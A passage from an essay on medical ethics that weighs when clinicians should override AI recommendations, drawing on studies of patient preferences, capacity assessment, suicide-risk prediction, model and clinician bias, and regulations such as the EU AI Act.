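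Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch have a different worry in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021). They expect AI systems to become so accurate that doctors will have a duty to follow them, but so complex that no doctor can understand how they reach their conclusions. They think patient-centred care requires the doctor and the patient to share information and reason together, and a doctor who can't follow the system's reasoning can't explain it to the patient.

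This objection is weaker than McDougall's in one respect. A patient choosing whether to take an anticoagulant mostly needs to know what is likely to happen with and without it. A doctor can explain that about seven people in 100 have another clot without the drug and about one in 100 with it, even if she doesn't know how a model calculated those numbers. She can't do this if the system only names a drug. But if a patient asks why the system rates her own risk as unusually high, it is a poor answer to say that nobody knows, particularly if her doctor disagrees with the rating.

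### The patient's authority and the clinician's

McDougall, Birch and Bjerring all defend the patient's part in the decision. Their arguments don't show that the clinician should prevail over the system, because the objection to PE-TER's developers imposing their view of bleeding on the patient also applies to Dr Parker imposing hers.

Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, explain why patients' authority differs from physicians'. Patients may decide for bad reasons or for no reason, because the decision is about how to live their own lives. Physicians have no such right. Society gives them discretion, including the freedom to depart from guidelines, because general rules can't anticipate every patient's circumstances and wishes. Their discretion exists to serve the patient's well-being and will, so a hospital may limit it if something else would do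 so better.

Funer and Wiesing conclude that if doctors demonstrably make better decisions for patients with an AI system, a doctor has no right to ignore the system. She may still reject a particular recommendation, and sometimes must, if she has arguments that it is not the best one for this patient. The patient's wishes can be such an argument. When Dr Parker relies on them, she is acting as the patient's representative, so the strength of her objection depends on how well she knows what the patient wants.

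Some evidence suggests that doctors' own feelings influence these decisions. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 people, nearly all of them practising physicians, invented cases of pulmonary embolism and leukaemia. Each case gave the benefits and harms of treatment and, in its first version, the probability above which treatment was justified. Fewer participants chose to treat as this threshold rose, as the formula predicts. But a model that also included how much they would regret withholding a useful treatment or giving a harmful one fitted their choices better.

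This was a small experiment with imaginary patients, and a doctor's regret may partly reflect what she thinks her patients would feel. Still, a doctor who once saw someone bleed to death on anticoagulants may set a higher threshold than her next patient would want. That threshold, unlike a cut-off in software, isn't written down for a colleague to check.

### How well clinicians know what patients want

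Albert Mulley, Chris Trimble and Glyn Elwyn call this problem "preference misdiagnosis" in *Stop the Silent Misdiagnosis* (2012). A doctor can identify the disease correctly and still be wrong about what the patient wants. In one of their examples, doctors believed that 71% of patients with breast cancer would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. They call such mistakes silent because a patient who never hears about an alternative has no reason to complain.

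P. J. Devereaux and colleagues found a similar gap over anticoagulants in *Differences between Perspectives of Physicians and Patients on Anticoagulation in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation* (2001). They asked 63 physicians who treated atrial fibrillation and 61 patients at high risk of developing it how much extra bleeding they would accept to prevent strokes. For the drug warfarin, the patients would accept an average of about 17 extra bleeds per 100 people over two years, and the physicians about 10. If Dr Parker resembles these physicians, she may be more willing to withhold anticoagulants than most of her patients would like.

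Both results are about patients in general, but a clinician doesn't have to guess from the average. Dr Parker knows that her patient fears the drug because the patient told her. Such conversations are the best support for the second half of the premise, but they support it only for clinicians who have had them. A radiologist who has never met the patient has no special insight into the patient's values, and neither does a doctor who spends her seven minutes on the symptoms and assumes she knows what the patient wants.

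### Asking patients and predicting their answers

A system could also ask patients about their values. Before making a recommendation, a value-flexible PE-TER might ask the patient how many bleeds they would accept to avoid one clot, and use the answer as *v* in the formula. Decision aids are much simpler tools, and they already help. In a 2024 Cochrane review of 209 studies, Dawn Stacey and colleagues found that people who used them were more likely to make informed choices that fitted their values.

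Many patients have no ready answer when asked to weigh the risk of a bleed against the risk of a clot. Their reply may depend on which risk the question mentions first, and they may discover what they want only by talking it over. A good clinician would also notice if the answer rested on a mistake, such as blaming anticoagulants for an earlier bleed that an ulcer had caused. But clinicians can steer patients without meaning to, and a program would at least put the question to everyone in the same words.

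Some patients can't answer because they are unconscious or have otherwise lost the capacity to decide. Doctors then usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted, but relatives are often wrong. David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler pooled 16 studies in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006) and found that relatives and other representatives predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly 68% of the time.

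Annette Rid and Wendler therefore proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014, which would estimate an incapacitated patient's wishes from those of similar people. Critics objected that this treats patients as members of a group. If most 75-year-olds with a certain illness refuse a ventilator, the predictor would estimate that a 75-year-old who had always wanted every possible treatment would probably refuse one too.

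Brian Earp, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues tried to answer this objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They proposed training a large language model on material by or about the individual, such as emails, social media posts and medical records, so that its predictions would reflect that person's outlook. They argue that this is technically feasible and ethically desirable, but the proposal was untested.

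One objection is that predicting a choice is different from letting someone make it. This would be a decisive reason not to use a predictor for a patient who is awake, since a doctor can ask the patient. The objection is weaker when the patient is unconscious, because relatives and doctors are also predicting. A more practical worry is that people rarely write about ventilators in their emails, and what they wrote when healthy may differ from what they would want when ill. The patient may also never have agreed to let a hospital search those emails.

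Researchers could check some of this by asking people who can still speak for themselves what they would want, then comparing how accurately the predictor, their relatives and their doctors guess those answers. If the predictor did best, that would cast doubt on the second premise for patients who can't communicate. The clinician could no longer claim to understand their values better than the system did, and respect for the patient would become a reason to favour the software.

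### What patients say about who should decide

Patients have preferences about who makes medical decisions as well as what is decided. In a West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 American adults, published in November 2026, 56% said they would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change or override them. Only 9% wanted AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review (Thompson, 2026, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*).

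In the survey's questions about medication, 49% of respondents were comfortable with AI choosing the drug if a doctor could override it, and 45% were comfortable with a doctor choosing and AI assisting. Only 11% were comfortable with no doctor involved. People seemed to care much more about whether a doctor could step in than about who made the first choice.

The researchers also surveyed 1,007 clinicians. Only 36% of the doctors thought most of their patients would be comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could override. This may be another preference misdiagnosis, although a doctor's guess about her own patients isn't directly comparable with a national average.

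Other American surveys found more reluctance. In Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), 3% of 3,488 adults were open to AI making a diagnosis on its own, 47% were open to it only with a final human review, and 41% were not open to it at all. 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor used AI for things like diagnosis and treatment. That question didn't mention that the doctor could override the system, which may partly explain why the answers were less favourable than Gallup's. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026) found that 62.9% of 1,000 adults would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines.

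None of these questions covered whose view should prevail when a doctor and an AI system conflict, but an older German survey did. In *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, Lennartz, Dratsch and colleagues (2021) gave questionnaires to patients awaiting scans in Cologne in early 2020. If a physician and an AI system disagreed about a diagnosis, 66.8% of the 229 patients wanted to follow the physician and 2.6% the system, while 24.5% were undecided and the rest gave no answer. The paper's headline figure of 96.2% in favour of the physician excludes patients who didn't choose a side.

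Those patients answered before chatbots became popular, and many had had cancer. On a five-point scale, they rated AI above physicians for planning treatment according to the latest science (3.96 to 3.71), but well below them for relieving patients' worries (2.16 to 4.15).

*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter, Habli and co-authors, 2025) describes mock consultations about starting insulin and having a caesarean section, prepared by a British project called Shared CAIRE. A panel of patients who reviewed the scenarios reacted badly to clinicians who disagreed with the AI system. They felt anxious and unsure whom to believe, and one expected to lose confidence in both. They also wondered why a clinic would have the system if its doctors didn't follow it. Clinicians and the actors who played patients later shared the concern about disagreement.

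The panel's discomfort is a reason for doctors to explain disagreements carefully, but it doesn't justify Dr Parker prescribing a drug she thinks is dangerous or hiding PE-TER's recommendation. She could tell the patient that PE-TER gives more weight to the clot and she gives more weight to the old bleeds, which is easier to accept than being told that one of them must have made a mistake.

### What these preferences justify

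A patient who wants a doctor to review the system's output has a good claim to that review, even if it makes the result slightly less accurate. People may choose a familiar local hospital over a better one 50 miles away, and they may value a human decision in the same way. But it would help them to know how much accuracy they might give up, and these surveys didn't include information on how often the doctor or the system would be right.

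Mistaken beliefs about accuracy could explain some of the answers, but probably not all. When Pew asked how AI would affect the accuracy of diagnoses, 29% expected it to improve, only 24% expected it to get worse, and many were unsure. Yet 88% either wanted a human to review an AI diagnosis or didn't want AI to make one. Nearly half thought AI would harm the relationship between patients and doctors. If it turns out that doctors don't make fewer mistakes than AI, patients who wanted a doctor for that reason should reconsider, but those who want a person to take an interest in their illness have no reason to.

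Majority opinion is also a weak basis for a permanent rule. In a poll for Ohio State University's medical centre, described in SSRS's *Among those who use AI, half of Americans rely on AI*, the share of respondents open to AI in their own care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in January 2026. People's behaviour may also differ from what they tell pollsters. Gallup estimated from an earlier survey that about 14 million American adults had skipped a visit to a health professional after using AI.

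Opinions also differ by income. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) to its survey shows that 43% of people with high incomes were comfortable with their doctor using AI for diagnosis and treatment, compared with 22% of those with low incomes. Respect for patients' preferences therefore seems to favour asking each patient over giving everyone what the majority wants. Pew Research Center also reports that 53% of Americans think they have little or no say over whether AI is used in their care, and that 63% would like more say.

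Even patients who insist on a doctor's review ask only that the doctor be able to override the system. They can consistently hope that she will follow it whenever it is more likely to be right. And when Dr Parker has laid out both options, her patient may well ask what she would do. That returns the decision to her, and she still has to work out how far to trust PE-TER.

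## Mental state and culture

Dr Parker learned of her patient's fear by asking. A patient's answer is harder to interpret when depression or confusion may have shaped it, or when the doctor and patient come from different cultures. Many people think these cases especially need a human judge. Stephenson et al. (2026) surveyed mental health professionals, who saw AI as a potentially useful addition to care but not a replacement for a clinician. Some worried that it would be dehumanising and culturally insensitive.

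### When a depressed patient refuses treatment

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular medical decision for oneself. In 1988 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso described four abilities it requires, which clinicians still assess. A patient must understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to her own situation, reason about the options in light of what she cares about, and express a choice. Capacity can come and go, and someone who can decide about a blood test may be unable to decide about surgery.

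Suppose Helen, who is 60, is in hospital with severe depression. She is barely eating, and two antidepressants have failed. An AI system recommends electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), in which doctors pass an electric current through the brain of a patient under general anaesthetic. ECT is among the most effective treatments for severe depression, but it can cause memory loss. Helen refuses it.

The system may be right that ECT would help Helen, but that doesn't determine whether she has the capacity to refuse it. People with capacity can refuse treatments that would help them, and many depressed people have capacity. In England and Wales, even a patient detained under mental health law can refuse ECT if she has capacity, except in an emergency. Helen's psychiatrist has to find out why she is refusing before anyone respects or overrides her decision.

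Helen might believe that doctors still give ECT without an anaesthetic, in which case a better explanation could change her mind. She might know that it helps most people but insist that it can't help her, because she deserves to be ill. That would be a failure of appreciation, the ability that depression most obviously threatens. Or she might say that a course of ECT ten years ago wiped out her memory of her daughter's wedding, and that she would rather try a third drug. A person in good health could reason the same way. The psychiatrist should also check that Helen gives the same answer the next day, that sedatives aren't clouding her thinking, and that no relative is pressing her to refuse.

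A system could do some of this work, such as asking Helen to explain ECT in her own words and searching her records for anything she said about it when she was well. Appreciation is harder to check with a form, because "it won't work for me" could express a delusion of guilt or a reasonable conclusion from last time. Someone has to ask why, listen to the reply and ask again. A psychiatrist in the room may also notice that Helen looks at her husband before every answer.

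Developers are trying to capture such cues. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) describes a dashboard that shows a psychologist the patient's words, tone of voice, gaze and facial expressions alongside the software's estimate of how severe the illness is. But the dashboard was tested with simulated psychologists, using 276 recorded interviews, so the results don't show whether it would help real clinicians.

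Clinicians' judgements of capacity are often unreliable. In 1997 Daniel Marson and colleagues had five physicians judge older people's capacity from videotaped interviews. The physicians agreed on 98% of judgements about healthy people but only 56% of those about people with mild Alzheimer's disease, hardly better than chance. A 2011 review by Laura Sessums and colleagues found that clinicians recognised only 42% of patients who lacked capacity, although they were usually right when they judged that a hospital patient lacked it.

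A structured interview helps a great deal. In 2005, Ruth Cairns and colleagues had two interviewers separately use one to assess psychiatric inpatients, and the interviewers' agreement reached 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that much of the skill lies in asking the right questions, which a hospital could teach or write into software. But agreement does not guarantee accuracy, and no test can later settle whether Helen had capacity that afternoon, as a scan may settle who was right about a clot.

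### Predicting suicide

Helen's psychiatrist will also want to know how likely she is to attempt suicide. Researchers can compare this kind of prediction with what happened. Nonacs (2025), in *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk*, describes a study led by Kate Bentley, Chris Kennedy and Taylor Burke, which covered 89,957 patients at 12 American hospitals. Clinicians asked each patient about suicidal thoughts, plans and past behaviour, then rated the overall risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers built statistical models from 87 items that the same clinicians had recorded during the assessments.

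The table shows how well each predicted suicide attempts over the next 90 days, measured by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who attempted suicide had received a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Where the assessment took place | Clinicians' overall rating | Best model |
|---|---|---|
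| Outpatient clinic | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Hospital ward | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 0.60 | 0.76 |

This resembles Wittman's 1941 result. The clinicians gathered useful information, and a formula combined it better than they did. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because a four-level rating produces many ties, which lower the AUC. A clinician who rates a patient as high risk will also try to prevent the attempt, and if she succeeds, her rating counts as a mistake.

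*Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) followed 1,818 psychiatric patients from one emergency department in Boston to test whether clinicians pick up something that other sources miss. The treating clinician estimated each patient's chance of a suicide attempt, and the patient spent about 25 minutes answering questions and doing two reaction-time tests on a tablet. For attempts within a month, models using the clinicians' survey answers had an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.71 for a score based on medical records and 0.76 for the patients' own answers. Adding the clinicians' assessments to the records raised the AUC to 0.75, so the assessments contained information that the records lacked. But adding them to the records and patients' answers combined made almost no difference.

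Nock and colleagues point out that people often disclose sensitive facts, such as childhood abuse, more readily to a computer than to a clinician. This weakens the idea that patients need a human to open up, at least for questions somebody has thought of in advance. The study has weaknesses too. About 40% of the patients did not complete the one-month survey, and the clinicians estimated what would happen without treatment, although many patients presumably received some.

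### Why most alarms are false

Even the better predictions are poor guides to what an individual will do. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies. In studies that followed patients over time, models identified about 46% of those who later went to hospital for self-harm and correctly ruled out about 95% of the rest. Clinicians did worse in a 2019 meta-analysis by Woodford and colleagues, which *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* discusses. The clinicians identified 31% of the people who went on to harm themselves and correctly ruled out 85% of the others.

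Suppose 1,000 people leave a psychiatric hospital. Spittal and colleagues estimate that 6.5% of such patients, or 65 in this group, will harm themselves and return to hospital within a year. Applying both sets of figures to this group gives the following result.

| | Clinicians | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk, later self-harm | 20 | 30 |
| Rated high risk, no self-harm | 140 | 47 |
| Rated low risk, later self-harm | 45 | 35 |

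One in eight of the clinicians' warnings is correct, compared with about two in five of the models'. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because the two meta-analyses covered different patients and Spittal and colleagues judged only three of their 53 studies to be at low risk of bias. Both methods do much worse at predicting deaths, which are rarer. About five of these 1,000 people would die by suicide within a year, and fewer than one in 20 of the people flagged by a model of this kind would be among them.

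The models' lead over clinicians is also less certain for deaths. Corke, Mullin and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, found that the odds of suicide were 11.6 times as high for people whom machine learning rated high risk as for those it rated lower risk. The figure for clinical judgement was 4.7, but few studies had tested clinicians, and the difference was not statistically significant. In studies that followed a group over time, 2.8% of the people rated high risk, across all methods, died by suicide.

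Nock and colleagues report a more useful result from their emergency department. The 29% of patients whom their model rated most at risk made 65% of the suicide attempts in the following month, and nearly a third of this group attempted suicide. These patients were in acute distress, and the researchers counted attempts reported in surveys as well as those in medical records. Spittal and colleagues excluded self-reported attempts, which partly explains why their estimates are much lower.

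Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate to decide who gets treatment. They recommend a needs assessment and effective follow-up care for everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm. If Helen's psychiatrist is worried about her but the system rates her as low risk, the rating is a weak reason to send her home, since more than half of those who harmed themselves in the example had a low rating. The psychiatrist's lack of worry would be an equally weak reason to ignore an alert. The treatment threshold also matters, because a safety plan is little trouble and worth making even at low risk, while keeping someone in hospital against her will needs a stronger justification.

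Language models have mostly been tested differently. Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) had three of them rate how appropriate various replies to a suicidal person would be, using a questionnaire used to train counsellors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings were closer to those of experts than mental health professionals' ratings had been in earlier studies, even after the professionals had received training. GPT-4o did about as well as counsellors with a master's degree, and Gemini 1.5 Pro about as well as untrained school staff. All three rated the replies more favourably than the experts did.

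In another 2025 study, McBain's team asked 13 clinicians to grade 30 questions about suicide by how risky it would be to answer them, then put each question to three chatbots 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude answered the safest questions and never directly answered the most dangerous ones, but for the questions in between, whether they answered directly did not follow the clinicians' grades. Newer models have since replaced all of these models. Neither study tested the models' predictions of what real patients would do, so the results can't show whether a language model would assess Helen better than her psychiatrist.

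### Symptoms and families across cultures

Culture affects which symptoms people mention. Gregory Simon and colleagues (1999) studied 1,146 people with major depression at primary care clinics in 14 countries. Overall, 69% came to the doctor with only physical complaints, such as headaches or tiredness, but the figure ranged from 45% to 95% across clinics. It was higher where patients had no regular doctor. Yet only 11% denied any psychological symptoms when asked directly.

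Anyone who took the first complaint at face value would easily miss those patients, and current language models may be prone to this. Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026) reports on six models that drafted replies to patients' online messages. Clinicians usually asked questions to narrow down the cause, such as when a pain had started, while the models tended to go straight to a diagnosis. The messages were not specifically about psychiatry, and developers could probably train a model to ask more questions. Still, a system that answers "headaches and tiredness" with advice about headaches would overlook many people with depression.

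Families also differ in who makes decisions. In 1995 Leslie Blackhall and colleagues asked 800 older people in Los Angeles about a patient with terminal cancer. Among European Americans, 65% thought the patient should decide about life support, compared with 28% of Korean Americans, who more often wanted the family to decide. Insisting on speaking to a Korean American patient alone might therefore distress her, but going straight to the patient's son because of these figures would wrong the 28% who wanted the patient to decide. As with other preferences, it is safest to ask the patient how much she wants to know and whom she wants involved.

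### Bias in models and in clinicians

A model can absorb the norms of its training data. If most of its medical text comes from one culture, it may treat sadness as the main sign of depression and assume that patients decide alone. If it learns from doctors' past decisions, it will learn their prejudices. Developers can also train a model to predict a misleading measure. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* mentions a system that put Black patients at a disadvantage by using health costs to decide who needed extra help. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the system underestimated Black patients' needs.

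Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested language models for such biases in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025). They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented, and varied the description of the patient while keeping the medical details the same. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six or seven times as often as the doctors who reviewed the cases thought necessary. They also suggested advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

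Clinicians who overruled such a model would sometimes correct a prejudice, but they have prejudices of their own. Kelly Hoffman and colleagues (2016) surveyed 222 white American medical students and trainee doctors. About half thought that at least one false claim about biological differences between races, such as that Black people have thicker skin, might be true. Those who did rated a Black patient's pain as lower than a white patient's and made less accurate treatment recommendations.

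Psychiatrists face a similar problem with diagnosis. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Charles Olbert and colleagues found that Black Americans were 2.4 times as likely as white Americans to be diagnosed with schizophrenia. Different rates of illness could explain part of this gap. But Michael Gara and colleagues (2019) found that, among clinic patients diagnosed with schizophrenia, Black patients were more likely than white patients to screen positive for major depression. This suggests that clinicians were overlooking signs of depression in their Black patients, even though they could see and talk to them.

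Bias is at least easier to measure in a model than in a doctor. Researchers can change one word in a case and run it again thousands of times, as Omar and colleagues did. The same test wouldn't work on a doctor, because she would notice that the cases differed only in the patient's race.

### The pain that X-rays missed

The strongest evidence that a model can detect something people miss comes from a study of knee pain by Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021). Black Americans with osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joints, report more knee pain than white Americans. Radiologists grade the damage on X-rays using the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, but most of the difference in pain remains when patients with the same grade are compared. Many researchers had therefore looked for causes outside the knee, such as stress. Pierson and colleagues considered whether the knees had damage that the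 scale, which was based on white British patients decades earlier, did not measure.

The researchers used X-rays from 4,172 Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Each had also filled in a questionnaire about pain during everyday movements, such as straightening the knee. The researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays to predict these pain scores, then tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other patients. If they had trained it to reproduce radiologists' grades instead, it would have learned to ignore whatever the radiologists ignored.

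In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients', on a 100-point scale. Among patients with the same grade from a radiologist, the gap was 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of the original gap. Among patients with the same score from the network, the gap was 6.1 points, so that score accounted for 43%. The network's score also accounted for about twice as much of the pain gap between income groups as the radiologist's grade did, and nearly four times as much of the gap between education groups.

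A network might get this result by working out a patient's race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients. Pierson and colleagues checked for this and found that the network predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade even within racial groups. When they retrained it without Black patients, it still reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did, compared with 4.9 times for networks trained on diverse groups of the same size.

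The finding could affect who gets a new knee, because doctors are more likely to operate when an X-ray looks bad. If the network's score replaced the radiologists' grade, the share of Black patients' knees with both severe pain and severe visible damage would rise from 11% to 22%. The researchers call the effect on surgery speculative, since they observed no surgical decisions and nobody knows whether these extra patients would benefit.

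More than half of the racial gap remained unexplained, and the network was a weak predictor of any one person's pain, accounting for 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade. The researchers could not say which features of the knee it was using. *Assessing Pain Research*, a review of methods for studying pain, warns that the result is uncommon and that machine learning more often risks preserving or worsening existing inequalities.

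The network in this study was useful because it showed that some of the patients' pain had a source in the knee that the standard grade missed. No doctor used the network, and doctors can already learn from patients that they are in pain. If a patient reports severe pain and the network predicts it, but a radiologist sees little damage, the network's output is a reason to take the patient's account more seriously. A doctor who overruled the network because of the grade would be giving an old scale more weight than what the patient says.

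### Therapists, chatbots and discrimination

Patients seem to see merit in both arguments. In a survey of 1,185 American adults by Columbia University's nursing school, published in JAMA Network Open in October 2026, 63.9% said they would be likely to use a licensed human therapist even after a three-month wait. The figure was 50.2% for a chatbot monitored by a therapist and available within a month, and 44.3% for a chatbot alone, available immediately. TechTarget's *What do patients think of AI in patient portal messages?* gives these percentages, and Folha de Pernambuco's *Maioria dos pacientes não segue orientações de saúde feitas por IA* gives the waiting times. People rated each option separately, so many were willing to use more than one.

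People preferred the human therapist despite the longest wait, which suggests the preference is fairly strong. But Folha de Pernambuco reports that people who had experienced discrimination in medical settings were more open than others to AI answers to medical questions. That finding was not about therapy, and the report doesn't explain it. One plausible reason is that people whose doctors have misunderstood them find the promise of an understanding doctor less attractive.

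### How far the second premise holds

The premise is that the clinician understands a patient's values, mental state and culture better than the system does. This is usually true of capacity today, because the clinician can have the necessary conversation with the patient. But a psychiatrist who concluded that Helen lacked capacity merely because she had refused the system's recommendation would have no such advantage. The clinician's observations are valuable for predicting suicide, but a model usually makes more accurate predictions from them. Cultural understanding varies between doctors. One who speaks the patient's language and knows her family may understand her far better than any current system, but one who relies on stereotypes may do worse, and a hospital can't tell from a medical licence which kind of doctor it has.

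If Helen's psychiatrist finds that she has capacity, her decision settles the conflict with the system. If she lacks capacity, somebody else must decide whether ECT is right for her, guided by what she would have wanted. The psychiatrist and the system may still disagree about that, and the psychiatrist can be right that Helen can't decide without being the better judge of whether ECT would help her.

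## Responsibility: should the person who answers for the decision make it?

The third premise of the argument for the clinician is that whoever answers for a decision should make it. A person who answers for a decision has to explain it to the people it affects, respond to their objections, and accept criticism or a penalty if the decision was bad. Philosophers call this answerability. Liability is narrower, and is the legal duty to pay compensation.

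Suppose Dr Parker's patient takes the full dose of anticoagulants and has a serious bleed. The family will want to know why anyone gave the drug to someone who had bled before. The argument for the third premise starts from their right to an explanation.

1. Patients have a right to somebody who can give reasons for a treatment decision and answer for it if it goes wrong.
2. An AI system can't be that somebody, so it should be the clinician.
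3. It would be unfair to make the clinician answer for a decision she was not free to change.

Therefore, the clinician must be free to decide, even against the system's advice.

If answering for a decision means giving reasons for it, the claim that an AI system can't do so has become harder to defend. A language model can explain its recommendation and respond to a doctor's objections. Its explanation may not match how it produced the recommendation, but doctors also sometimes think of their reasons after deciding. The claim is much stronger if answering for a decision means facing penalties, because nobody can strike a model off the medical register or make it pay damages.

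However, a company or a hospital can pay damages. So even if the system can't answer for a decision, the clinician isn't the only one who could, and the second step needs a further reason for choosing her. The usual reason is that she knows the patient and acts on the advice, but this is convincing only if she has real control over what happens.

### A second doctor for every conflict

Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel, ethicists at RWTH Aachen University, think that responsibility requires something more specific than letting the clinician choose freely. They set out their argument in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2021), before chatbots became popular. It begins with how doctors consult each other. A patient or doctor may ask for a second opinion, or a rule may require one, as in German breast cancer screening. In each case, the second doctor should take as much care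 as if she were making the first diagnosis, and her view deserves as much weight as the first doctor's.

If two doctors disagree, the one in charge can't simply dismiss her colleague's view. She has to justify her final diagnosis by exchanging reasons with him. One doctor may point out a shadow on the scan that the other missed, or they may agree that they need another test. Both contribute to the result and share responsibility for it, although the law usually holds the doctor in charge liable.

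Kempt and Nagel argue that a doctor can't do this with an AI system. The system's output depends on data, so her reasons won't change it, however good they are. She could adjust its settings until it gave an answer she found sensible, but then it would no longer be a check on her judgement. Tools that show which features influenced an output help only a little, because she has to use her own assumptions to interpret them. She can neither confirm nor refute the system's recommendation, yet she must answer for whichever course she takes.

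Their solution, the "rule of disagreement", requires a second opinion from another physician when an AI system's diagnosis contradicts that of the physician in charge. If the two diagnoses agree, nobody else needs to be involved. They compare such a conflict to one with a colleague who gives a different diagnosis and dies before explaining it. However good the colleague's record was, they say, the physician in charge shouldn't just adopt the diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it.

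The comparison helps them less than it seems to. If the dead colleague had been right in nearly all such disagreements, the doctor would be reckless to ignore the note. She should get another opinion if she can, but if she can't, the colleague's record is a good reason to act on the diagnosis. She could explain this to the patient and take responsibility for the decision herself.

### Urgency, cost and shared mistakes

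The rule does not provide for emergencies. At three in the morning Dr Parker may be the only senior doctor available, and a patient with a clot can deteriorate before a colleague calls back. Until then she needs a default, and a sensible one is whichever option is easiest to undo. Heparin given through a drip, for example, wears off within hours, sooner than a long-acting anticoagulant. Even a short period on heparin carries some risk for this patient, so Dr Parker would still have to choose between two dangers on her own.

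How much work the rule adds depends on how often the doctor and the system disagree. In the American study, radiologists and a clot detector disagreed on about one scan in 30, so a second radiologist would have had little extra work. In the study of acute complaints that Sensible Medicine discussed, the doctor's and the system's recommendations differed in 199 of 461 visits, so the rule would have required a second doctor for more than four visits in ten. Some of those differences were presumably minor. Kempt and Nagel apply the rule only when the system contradicts the doctor's diagnosis, but a hospital would still have to decide how large a difference counts as a contradiction.

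Kempt and Nagel accept that their rule gives up some of the speed and savings expected from AI, and that it assumes doctors are available. Where there are none, they think the need for medical care outweighs the worry about who would answer for a wrong diagnosis. This is a large concession, because it means a patient's right to an answerable decision-maker can give way to the patient's need for treatment. Someone could then ask why that right shouldn't also give way in a well-staffed hospital if the AI system were much more accurate than the doctors.

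A second doctor may also repeat the first one's mistake. Suppose a doctor and a system disagree about whether each of 100 patients has a clot. The system is right in 60 cases and the doctor in 40. When the first doctor is right, the second agrees with her nine times in ten.

| Whose view decides | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The first doctor | 40 |
| The system | 60 |
| A second doctor who repeats 50% of the first doctor's errors | 66 |
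| A second doctor who repeats 70% of the first doctor's errors | 54 |

In this example, calling a second doctor is more accurate than following the system only if she repeats fewer than 60% of the first doctor's errors. It is more accurate than following the first doctor unless she repeats more than about 93% of them. Whether the rule improves accuracy therefore depends on what the hospital would do without it.

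Doctors who trained together and look at the same misleading scan will often make the same mistake, and a junior doctor may hesitate to contradict a senior one. A hospital could reduce the problem by having the second doctor record a diagnosis before she learns what the first doctor or the system concluded. The two doctors could exchange reasons afterwards, as Kempt and Nagel want.

### The rules on overriding an AI system

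Most official rules give the clinician power over the system's output without telling her when to use that power. In its 2021 guidance, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, the World Health Organization (WHO) said that humans should remain in control of health systems and medical decisions. It also acknowledged that there were no clear rules for determining who is right when a doctor and an AI system disagree. The system adds little if the doctor ignores it, but accepting its decision may weaken her authority and accountability. WHO suggested that governments consider funds to compensate injured patients without requiring proof of fault.

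Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives the overseers of a high-risk system the power to reject its output. Developers must also design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and stop it. Overseers should stay aware of the danger of relying on it too much, and hospitals and other users must choose overseers who have the necessary training and authority. None of these requirements would settle whether Dr Parker should reverse PE-TER's recommendation. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, the Act requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This is rather like Kempt and Nagel's rule, but it doesn't apply to medicine.

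These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The later date is for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. These products include medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale (Berz, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, 2026).

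The American Medical Association takes a broader approach in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, a framework released in August 2026. It lists five lasting responsibilities of physicians, including clinical judgement and the responsible use of technology. Under it, physicians should balance competing risks, make decisions that reflect each patient's circumstances, and remain accountable. The framework gives physicians no explicit power to override an AI system and has no rule for conflicts. Its closest provision is a duty to "intervene when technology fails to serve the needs of individual patients". Dr Parker could apply this duty only if she already knew that PE-TER was failing her patient.

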